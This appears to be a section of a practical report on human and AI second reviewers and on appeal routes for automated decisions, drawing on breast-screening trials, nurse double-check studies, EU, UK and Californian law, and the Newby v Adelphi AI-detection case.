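Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on second readers because researchers can follow the women for years and learn who had cancer. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, two readers plus an arbiter is the European standard, while one reader is the norm in the United States.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Two radiologists read each one without seeing each other's decisions, and either could recall the woman. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%, but also recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer. Each additional cancer found therefore took about 1,200 extra readings and came with between six and seven false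 alarms.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of *r*. Over the two years until the next screening round, 168 more cancers were found that neither radiologist had flagged. With those included, the first readers missed 29% of all cancers and both readers missed 19%. If the second readers were as good as the first, *r* is about 0.54. The true value is probably lower, because no reader could have seen some of those cancers on the scan.

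The Dutch programme could easily justify this cost. In 2014 an examination cost €66, and less than a tenth of that went to radiologists. If half of their share paid for second readings, the programme spent at most about €4,000 on reading time for each additional cancer detected. That figure excludes the cost of the tests on healthy women. Coolen and colleagues also caution that radiologists who know someone else will read the scan may read differently from those working alone.

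The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard double reading or a new procedure, in which AI scored each scan's risk, sent the scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

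*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. For every 1,000 women screened with AI, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers within two years that screening had missed, compared with 1.76 for standard double reading. This shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but the difference is too small to establish that it was better on this measure. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

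The trial is strong evidence that an organisation can drop many second readings without missing more cases. But the AI both chose the scans and marked them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. A hospital with an ordinary referral tool would have to check that the tool's scores are good enough to decide which letters get a second reading.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

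Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found only three good-quality studies of this practice. One linked it to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies in the review examined whether double-checking prevented harm to patients.

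One reason for the poor results is that the second check is seldom independent of the first. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, and the nurses almost always did one. But both nurses worked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In more than 92%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose they had already worked out.

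These required checks had no clear effect on errors, but when nurses chose to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked the doses that most needed a second look, or the nurses who asked for help may have been more careful. In either case, the hospital could let its specialists ask for a second opinion on any letter, as well as sending some letters to a second reader automatically.

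*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which looked at why nurses skip double checks. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no colleague available and believing a check was unnecessary all contributed to this. One nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Its researchers described the second signature as "performative at best". Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent double checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

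In a recent randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses completed simulations containing errors planted by researchers. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently of each other found 77.7%. If the second nurse had been as good as the first and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found 88.6%. The shortfall corresponds to an *r* of about 0.49, close to the Dutch estimate for radiologists, although here it also includes any loss of effort from working in pairs.

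The effect of pairing depended heavily on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience detected 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses detected 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each independent check added about five minutes per set of medicines. An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that double checks caught more errors but still missed many.

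Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when a second check is warranted. Westbrook, who worked on both the observational study and the 2026 trial, points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory checks. Researchers monitored 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths. The checks are estimated to cost the NHS between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, according to the trial registry entry for a study of reducing them, which is due to run until April 2028 (ISRCTN, 2026).

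Westbrook's argument is convincing for routine checks as busy wards actually do them, but weaker for independent checks by experienced staff, who did much better in pairs. A deployer that can't give its second reviewers time to work separately should expect results like those on the wards.

### When people know that someone else will check

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than they would if working alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The nurse trial found signs of this, as less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Adding a second reviewer can therefore make the first one worse, and the formula above doesn't account for this because it keeps *q* the same.

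People don't always loaf when they share a task. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had participants search blurred images for a rare letter. Some worked alone and others in pairs, without seeing their partner's results. Those in pairs searched for as long as those working alone. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people of the same ability missed targets independently.

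In these pairs, one member missed about 50% of the targets and the other about 54%. Neither member found 29% of the targets, close to the 27% expected by chance, so their misses were almost unrelated, unlike those of the radiologists and nurses. This is probably because time pressure made participants overlook targets more or less at random.

In another of Cymek's experiments, second inspectors could see marks that a reliable partner had supposedly made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they did not search for significantly less time than people working alone. Pairs still found more targets than individuals. Earlier research that Cymek describes found a much larger drop in effort when second inspectors could see their partner's answers and had other tasks to do at the same time, but no such drop when the checks were blind.

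The participants were mostly students who worked for about an hour, so reviewers who do this for years may behave differently. The results still support hiding the first answer from second reviewers and giving them time with no other duties. Recording each reviewer's answer separately should also help, because people put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what.

People may also relax when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct for most of the session, but then it missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups inspected almost the entire surface of each board,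 so a record of what reviewers opened on their screens would not have revealed the difference.

### AI as the second reviewer

An AI system doesn't get tired and can read every case at little cost, so it is an obvious candidate for the second check. The best evidence again comes from breast screening, where the AI checks a person's work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software included a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

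The alert appeared 2,233 times among 260,739 women and contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. The other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Overall, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, without recalling more women. However, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but their result is less certain than one from a randomised trial.

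The AI also made mistakes that people corrected. It tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers in those scans.

British researchers used old scans with known outcomes to test replacing the second radiologist with AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that a person and an AI together detected 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had detected. This suggests that people and AI make different mistakes. But these results are from before arbitration, and much of the gain disappeared once arbiters were involved.

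In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers arbitrate cases from a group of 50,000 women. With AI as the second reader, the final decisions were about as accurate as with two people, and the number of first and second readings fell by 46%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

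The arbiters also overruled the AI in 93 cases in which the woman did have cancer. In 80 of these, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. The arbiters had some reason to overrule the AI, because in many of the cases it had marked the wrong place on the scan. But a deployer that adds an AI reviewer will benefit only if the person who settles disagreements can tell when the AI is right. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, instead kept both human readers and used AI to send extra cases to arbitration. This found more cancers but did not reduce the number of human readings.

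Using AI to check another AI's output is riskier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. Switching to a more accurate checker may therefore increase the number of errors that both models make.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If a model accepted both claims, the contradiction exposed an error. But if two models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, their answers didn't reveal the mistake. Similarly, a letter that two tools both label routine may still concern an urgent patient.

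A second AI can still help choose which cases a person should read. Suppose the hospital buys another tool that is exactly as accurate as the first, and *r* is 0.5 for both kinds of error. The new tool would label as urgent 90 of the 200 patients the first tool missed, along with about 430 routine patients. If the first reviewer's misses were unrelated to the new tool's, that reviewer would also have missed about 36 of the 90. A second specialist who caught 60% of those 36 would find about 22 patients by reading about 520 letters in 17 hours, or one patient every 48 minutes.

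That is a much better return than any second reading in the earlier table, but only if the two tools make fairly different mistakes. With *r* = 0.9, which is conceivable if both products use the same underlying model, the specialist would find only about four patients. The hospital should therefore run both tools on old letters and count their shared errors before it buys the second one. It should also ask both providers which model their product uses.

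The law limits what the second AI can replace. Article 14(5) requires two "natural persons" to confirm a biometric match, so software cannot be either of them. Kelly and colleagues point out that the NHS breast screening programme also requires two human readers. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, a decision that two AI systems reach together is still solely automated if no person considers the case. If a hospital let the tool's label stand whenever a second tool agreed, the second tool would be an extra check but would not count as human involvement.

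## Building an appeal route that can change the decision

After one specialist has reviewed the hospital's routine cases, the hospital tells 16,838 patients that they can wait for an ordinary appointment, but it is wrong about 80 of them.

An appeal can add information that the family doctor's letter left out, such as the fact that a patient's pain now wakes them every night. For that to work, the patient must know there is a decision to challenge, see what it was based on, be able to file the appeal, and reach a person who can change the decision before the delay harms them.

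The law guarantees only parts of this appeal route. EU and UK data protection law gives people the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision only when the decision is solely automated. A hospital whose specialist properly considers every letter may therefore not owe its patients these rights, but it still needs an appeal route for patients the specialist misses.

### Telling people there is a decision to challenge

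People often don't realise that a decision about them was automated. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a man named Jason whom a housing system never invited to view a property. He had to request his own data to discover that the software had miscalculated his income and excluded him. When researchers working for the Dutch data protection authority described a similar situation to 1,480 residents, only 36% thought an algorithm was a probable cause.

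A deployer can give notice in its privacy policy, on the application form or in the decision letter. Deployers usually go wrong by relying on the privacy policy, which few people read or remember months later. The UK regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to explain how to challenge a decision when they deliver it. The hospital already sends each patient a letter, so it only needs to add a few lines. The letter should also make clear that the hospital has made a decision. A patient who reads "Your appointment is on 14 March" may not realise there is anything to challenge, whereas "we have decided that your referral is not urgent" identifies the decision they can dispute.

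A deployer may be unsure which people are affected seriously enough by a decision to need safeguards such as an appeal. Freezing a bank account, for example, can be disastrous for one customer but only inconvenient for another. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to all such decisions unless they can confidently tell who is seriously affected.

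### Giving reasons that someone can dispute

Good reasons name the facts that decided the case and, where possible, the facts that would have changed it. If a patient is told "you had a normal scan in May", they can dispute it, for instance because they never had a scan. They can't argue with "your referral did not meet our criteria for urgency", because it leaves out what the specialist believed.

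In the ICO draft's loan example, an applicant might need to know what data the lender used and from what period, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation should also disclose whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. Repeating the privacy notice's general description doesn't meet this duty. The ICO points out that vague reasons also create work, because people may appeal just to find out what happened.

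The hospital already has the material. Its specialists type a few words about the fact that decided each case, and the letter can include them:

> We have placed you in the routine queue. Software sorted your referral as routine, and a specialist read your doctor's letter and agreed. The letter describes knee pain for two years and a normal scan in May. It does not mention fever, weight loss or pain that wakes you at night. If you have any of these, or if the letter is wrong, please ring us. Someone else can ring for you, and we can arrange an interpreter. A different specialist will give you an answer within two working days.

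### What the EU court required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what the agency should hand over, so it asked the EU court.

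In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

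Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret, but the court did not accept this as a complete answer. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

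The ruling gives a deployer that buys its system a reason to reread the contract. A college can't describe the principles its marking tool applied if the provider never explained them. The college should obtain that information before it signs, along with a promise that the provider will help explain individual results.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The GDPR right that the court interpreted covers automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only if the system is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The college's marking tool would therefore fall within the article, but a referral tool that is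 high-risk only as a medical device would not. The Article 86 right probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's page. "Our staff use AI to support marking" barely covers the role and leaves out the decision. A better answer would be: "The software gave your essay 58. Your teacher read it and kept that mark, because the second half does not address the question." A student can dispute every part of that, including whether the teacher read the essay.

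Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the explanation required by Article 86 should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation must let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR will remain the main source of explanations for fully automated decisions.

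### General and specific explanations

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes its central distinction:

- A general explanation covers how the organisation makes this kind of decision, which categories of data it may use and how much weight each factor usually has. The organisation always provides it, normally before the decision, for instance on the application form.
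- A specific explanation covers one person's decision. It gives the data that counted, their weight in this case, any intermediate scores or categories, and how all this led to the result. The organisation provides it on request.

The draft recommends presenting explanations in layers. A short first layer gives the decision, the data that most affected it, its consequences and the person's rights, and the reader can click through for the rest.

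This design's weak point is that people have to request reasons. An organisation normally has a month to respond, so someone could wait weeks before they can start an appeal. The UK draft requires organisations to provide decision-specific information for every solely automated decision without being asked, which is better for anyone who is in a hurry or doesn't know they can ask.

The Dutch draft is good on wording. It cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reproduces one of the draft's bad examples, in which a lender tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested influenced the decision most.

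Naming the main factor behind a decision leaves a lot out. The draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Such comparisons can expose discrimination that a list of factors might hide. But the authority cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision fully enough for the person affected to check it, so staff may have to add context.

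The authority knows of no technique that explains some opaque models well enough. Before using such a model, an organisation must find out whether it will be able to explain the results. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because the answer will be a plausible justification of the output, not an account of how the system produced it. A college that lets a language model decide marks alone therefore can't ask the model "why 58?" and forward the reply. A teacher who decides the mark can give reasons, provided they are the teacher's own.

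The consultation closed in May 2026, and the authority planned to publish the final guidance later that year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

### A simple way to file, with help

In the Dutch survey, 19% of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Of these people, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% did not complain to anyone. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point. The respondents all belonged to a citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the survey, so the general public may well complain even less.

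A deployer decides how people can appeal, who may do so and what information they must provide. An online form is cheap to process, but if it requires an account, a reference number and "grounds for appeal", many people will give up. The hospital should require only a name and date of birth, and accept appeals by phone, on paper or in person. Saying "I think this is wrong" should be enough to start an appeal. The ICO writes that the process "doesn't have to be complicated", yet its study of recruitment found that employers do not consistently make sure candidates can challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

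Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes amendments that one legislator proposed to make the UK's new rules more precise while they were before Parliament. Under these amendments, a challenge would be free, quick and easy to find, without deceptive design. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) offers a longer checklist, which includes several languages, fee waivers, assistance, set deadlines and protection against retaliation. The paper combines the checklist with other criteria into a score between 0 and 1. The checklist is useful for finding gaps, but an organisation could meet every item on it and still reject every appeal.

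Fear of retaliation can stop people from appealing. A student who expects the same teacher to mark next month's essay may not dare to question this month's mark. Appeals should therefore go to an office or another member of staff, and the teacher need not learn who appealed until the person deciding the appeal has to ask about the mark.

Many people also need someone to appeal with them or for them. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, used interviews about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals to study what people need to contest a decision. Whether they could do so depended on officials and third parties as well as their own determination. The hospital should let relatives, advice workers and family doctors file appeals. Family doctors are especially helpful because they can tell which patients have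 been put in the wrong queue and know what they left out of the letter.

### Pausing the decision while the appeal runs

During an appeal, the deployer can leave the decision in force, suspend it, or give the person a provisional outcome. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If a platform suspends a driver's account because of low ratings, letting the driver work for another week does little harm, while wrongly keeping them off the platform costs them a week's income. If the driver is suspected of violence towards passengers, the platform has good reason to keep the suspension in place and hear the appeal within a day.

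The US Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit card customers withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. Suspending the decision during the dispute works there because the customer still has the money. It would not help the hospital's patients, who would keep waiting. They need a provisional early appointment, which the hospital releases if the appeal fails.

The number of early appointments the hospital has to hold for patients who appeal depends mostly on how fast it decides each appeal. Suppose it receives 176 appeals over 250 working days. If each takes two working days, only one or two are open at any time, so the hospital has to hold one or two appointments. If each takes a month, about 15 are open at once, and the provisional appointments start to displace other urgent patients.

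Organisations often hear an appeal too late for the person to get what they lost. A student can win a higher mark in November and find that the advanced class filled up in September. The college should keep a place open or decide appeals before the class starts.

### A new decider with the full file

The worst way to decide an appeal is to run the case through the same tool again. The same letter will normally produce the same label, the decider will take this as confirmation, and all 80 patients will stay where they are. Checking only whether the first reviewer followed the procedure is nearly as bad, because that reviewer may have followed it perfectly and still been wrong about the patient.

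UK guidance calls this later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from meaningful human involvement in the original decision. It begins only when the affected person asks for it, so spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention. The ICO expects this reviewer to have the same authority and training as a reviewer involved in the original decision. The reviewer also needs all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, must consider whatever the person adds, and should keep a record of the review.

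At the hospital, it would help if the person deciding the appeal read the letter, the patient's records and the patient's new information, and chose a priority, before seeing the tool's label or the first specialist's note. They would still need to read the note afterwards, because the reply has to address it. Each appeal might take 45 minutes: ten to read the file, 15 to talk to the patient, ten to phone the practice and ten to write the answer.

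The deployer must also decide whether an appeal can leave someone with a worse result. If a student who challenges a mark of 58 might end up with a 54, some students with a good case will not appeal. Promising never to lower a result encourages appeals, including weak ones. Where errors are hard for the affected person to see, as with marks, the promise is probably worth the extra work of reviewing them.

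### A reasoned answer by a deadline

Under the UK rules, an organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person about the extension and explain why within the first month.

Taking the legal maximum time to answer an appeal would be dangerous at the hospital, where an urgent patient needs to be in clinic within days. The hospital should base its deadline on the harm that waiting does, which is why its letter gives two working days. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, such as letting the patient keep the provisional appointment. That would give managers a reason to staff the appeals desk during holiday periods such as August.

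The answer to an appeal should address what the person said, for example, "You told us that the pain wakes you at night. This makes an infection or a tumour more likely, so we will see you on Thursday." A reply such as "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" suggests that nobody read the appeal. A refusal needs the same care, because the patient has to know which new symptom should make them ring again.

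### A remedy that undoes the consequences

A successful appeal often changes only the record. A hospital clerk changes "routine" to "urgent" in the database, but the patient keeps the March appointment because another department runs the bookings. The hospital's role chart therefore lets whoever decides the appeal book the earlier appointment directly.

Further remedies depend on what the error has caused. A college may need to admit the student to the advanced class and help them catch up. A benefits office that wrongly flagged a claimant for fraud should repay what it withheld and tell every organisation it shared the flag with, or the claimant will have to contest the same suspicion elsewhere. For losses that can't be reversed, such as three months of untreated illness, the organisation can only apologise and pay compensation.

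One successful appeal may point to many other errors. If a patient wins because the practice wrote only two lines, the hospital should recheck its decisions about that practice's other patients, even those who have not complained. The ICO recommends monitoring the results of human reviews, since frequent changes to challenged decisions may reveal a fault in the system.

### An outside body

Everyone who decides an internal appeal works for the organisation that made the decision, so the last stage should be with an outside body, such as an ombudsman, a regulator, a neighbouring organisation or a court. These bodies can do different things, but deployers often list only a name and address. A data protection authority, for example, can order an organisation to explain or correct its use of someone's data, but it is the wrong place to ask for an earlier appointment. The refusal letter should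 state what each body can do and how long it usually takes.

Only 5% of the Dutch respondents who had suffered an unexplained adverse decision contacted the data protection authority. Those who do may wait a long time. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract reached the EU's highest court before anyone settled what she was entitled to know. An agreement with a neighbouring hospital to reread disputed letters within a week would help patients more than a right to sue, though they should have both.

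### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about people, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* explains. Consumers can normally opt out, and the business must then decide about them in another way. But the business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision, according to Lowenstein's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). This exception has further detailed requirements, according to the law firm Kegler Brown.

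Before using the technology, the business must tell people how to opt out or, if it relies on the exception, how to appeal to a human. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to issue these notices, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

The two rights protect different people. An opt-out applies before the decision and doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error, whereas an appeal helps only those who suspect one. A refused borrower will certainly notice the refusal, so an appeal may serve them just as well. An opt-out would be safer for the hospital's patients, because a missed patient gets the same letter as everyone else.

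California's exception depends on the reviewer having authority to overturn the decision, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the system will seldom use that authority. The regulations set a more demanding standard in a separate test, which exempts a business from the rules altogether if people are sufficiently involved in its decisions. According to National Law Review, those people must be trained to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have explicit authority to make or alter the decision. A business would be wise to expect the same of its appeal reviewers.

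### How many appeals to expect

The hospital needs to set aside staff time for appeals. Suppose 10% of the 80 wrongly placed patients appeal because their symptoms worry them, and 1% of the other 16,758 do. The hospital would receive 8 justified appeals and about 168 others. At 45 minutes each, these 176 appeals would take 132 hours a year, or roughly half an hour every working day. Even if every justified appeal succeeded, the 72 urgent patients who did not appeal would remain in the ordinary queue.

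The letter's wording can change these figures greatly. A letter that lists the symptoms that matter might lead 40% of the wrongly placed patients to appeal, and 2% of the correctly placed ones. A vague warning that "AI was used in your care" might alarm 5% of the correctly placed patients without helping the wrongly placed ones recognise the error.

| | First estimate | Letter lists symptoms | Vague warning |
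|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongly placed patients who appeal | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of other patients who appeal | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Appeals | 176 | 367 | 846 |
| Hours | 132 | 275 | 634 |
| Urgent patients found | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Urgent patients still missed | 72 | 48 | 72 |
| Hours per urgent patient found | 16.5 | 8.6 | 79 |

On the first estimate, finding one wrongly placed patient takes 4.8 hours of staff time through the specialist's first reading and more than three times as long through appeals. The hospital should therefore never drop a review on the grounds that patients can appeal. Errors are still more common among appeals than in the pile of letters they come from. About one appeal in 22 is justified, while only one letter in 210 in that pile concerns a wrongly placed patient.

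The 4.5% overturn rate here covers only the patients who appealed, so it doesn't prove that the labels are reliable. An appeal decider who always reran the tool would produce an overturn rate of zero, however many labels were wrong. For comparison, insurers often reverse a large share of the refusals that patients challenge, but patients challenge very few.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

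Researchers have mostly studied whether an appeal route makes a decision seem fairer. In an experiment with participants recruited online, Yurrita Semperena and colleagues varied whether decisions came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals made the information and the procedure seem fairer to people, but human oversight had no clear effect.

A later study, which combined interviews with a large survey, did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. Perceived fairness also depended on who the human decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that organisations should see human intervention as more than a person making the final decision. The study used scenarios about loans and illegal holiday rentals, so people who have actually been refused a loan may react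 differently.

None of these results shows that an appeal corrects errors. The hospital could send all 176 appellants a clear, sympathetic letter, rerun the tool and change nothing, and many of them might still feel fairly treated, including the eight who are seriously ill. It could also phone the urgent patients' doctors and move those patients to the right queue without them ever knowing that anything had gone wrong.

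Perceived fairness still has some practical value, because the hospital will turn down 168 of the 176 appeals, and patients who felt that someone listened are probably more likely to ring again if they get worse. The hospital should measure perceived fairness and corrected decisions separately, by asking appellants whether they understood the answer and by counting how many wrongly placed patients it moved.

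### Should there be a right to contest?

Many American proposals for regulating AI have relied on audits and impact assessments, which evaluate a system as a whole. An audit can show that the hospital's tool misses one urgent patient in ten, but not whether a particular woman in the queue is one of them. The case for an individual right to contest decisions starts from this limitation. Someone with a personal stake in a decision will look for errors in it that nobody else is looking for.

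There are reasons to allow appeals besides accuracy. An algorithm treats people as members of a category, and someone it has put in the wrong category can reasonably claim a hearing before that classification determines what happens to them. Appeals also make an organisation more accountable, because it has to answer questions from the people affected, whereas it largely chooses the questions in its own audits. These reasons apply as much to a private bank or insurer as to a public body when their decisions have comparable effects.

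The obvious objection to appeals is their cost. CalChamber (2025), which represents businesses in California, also complained that the state's draft rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Hearing appeals is expensive, as the hospital's 132 hours show. But wrong decisions do harm whether or not anyone hears appeals, and without a way to challenge them, the people affected bear all of it. A deployer should include appeals in the business case for a system, so that it knows whether it can afford to run both.

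Appeals can also delay others. The specialist who spends 132 hours on them could have read almost 4,000 routine letters at two minutes each. This is a good reason to give appeals their own staff time and to have a nurse ring each appellant on the first day, so that the specialist hears about the most worrying symptoms first.

People can game an appeal route too. If the hospital lists the symptoms that count, some patients will claim to have them. The specialist can ask questions and check the records, and a patient who still lies successfully gains one early appointment, which is acceptable given that the route finds 24 more urgent patients. The risk is greater when an organisation looks for fraud, since revealing an exact threshold lets people stay just below it. The Dutch draft allows an organisation to limit its explanation for this reason, but only if the risk is concrete. The organisation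 must still explain as much as it can and say that it has left something out. The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed organisations to refuse a request for personal data made solely to obtain compensation, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports. That exception is narrow and does not justify ignoring someone who wants a decision corrected.

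A harder objection to answer is that appeals favour people who are already good at getting what they need. Suppose 40 of the 80 wrongly placed patients read English easily and 40 don't. If 18% of the first group appeal and 2% of the second, the overall rate is still 10%, but seven of the eight patients whom the hospital helps will come from the first group. The appeal route will have corrected some errors, but the remaining ones will fall more heavily on patients who don't read English easily.

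Translated letters and help by phone will narrow this gap but probably won't close it. The hospital should compare the patients who appeal with those in the queue, and set aside some staff time for patients who are unlikely to ring. If hardly anyone from one district appeals, a nurse could phone a sample of its patients and ask about the symptoms listed in the letter.

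## Students: misconduct accusations and machine-marked work

Schools and universities use AI both to look for cheating and to mark work, and the two uses go wrong in different ways. Unlike the patients whom the hospital's tool misses, a student accused of letting AI write an essay knows there is a decision to challenge, but a student with a wrong mark often doesn't.

### Newby v Adelphi University

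Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024 and joined its support programme for autistic students. In November he submitted a history essay that one of the programme's tutors had helped him with. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI, because the detection service Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. According to the professor's report, Newby said that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not written the essay. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. Newby sent these results to the university.

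According to the judge who later heard the case (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*), the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, wrote on 3 December that the professor had found Newby responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. The next day Oelze emailed Newby in some surprise. Oelze had expected Lacombe's team to study the file and reach their own decision, but it seemed that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby's appeal went to Lacombe, who rejected it two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the professor's evidence and found it good enough.

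The professor thought the report would start an investigation, but the officer wrote the letter as if the report were the result of one, so each could believe the other had done the checking.

Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. Marber found four faults:

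- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which the finding rested.
- Adelphi's rules promise students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one.
- Lacombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
- Lacombe issued the finding and also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The court did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is reliable. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin is reliable and that Oelze also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading. Newby's two scores of 0% were also weak evidence, since they came from the same kind of tool. Adelphi might have reached the same finding lawfully if it had allowed an adviser, answered Newby's evidence and sent the appeal to someone new.

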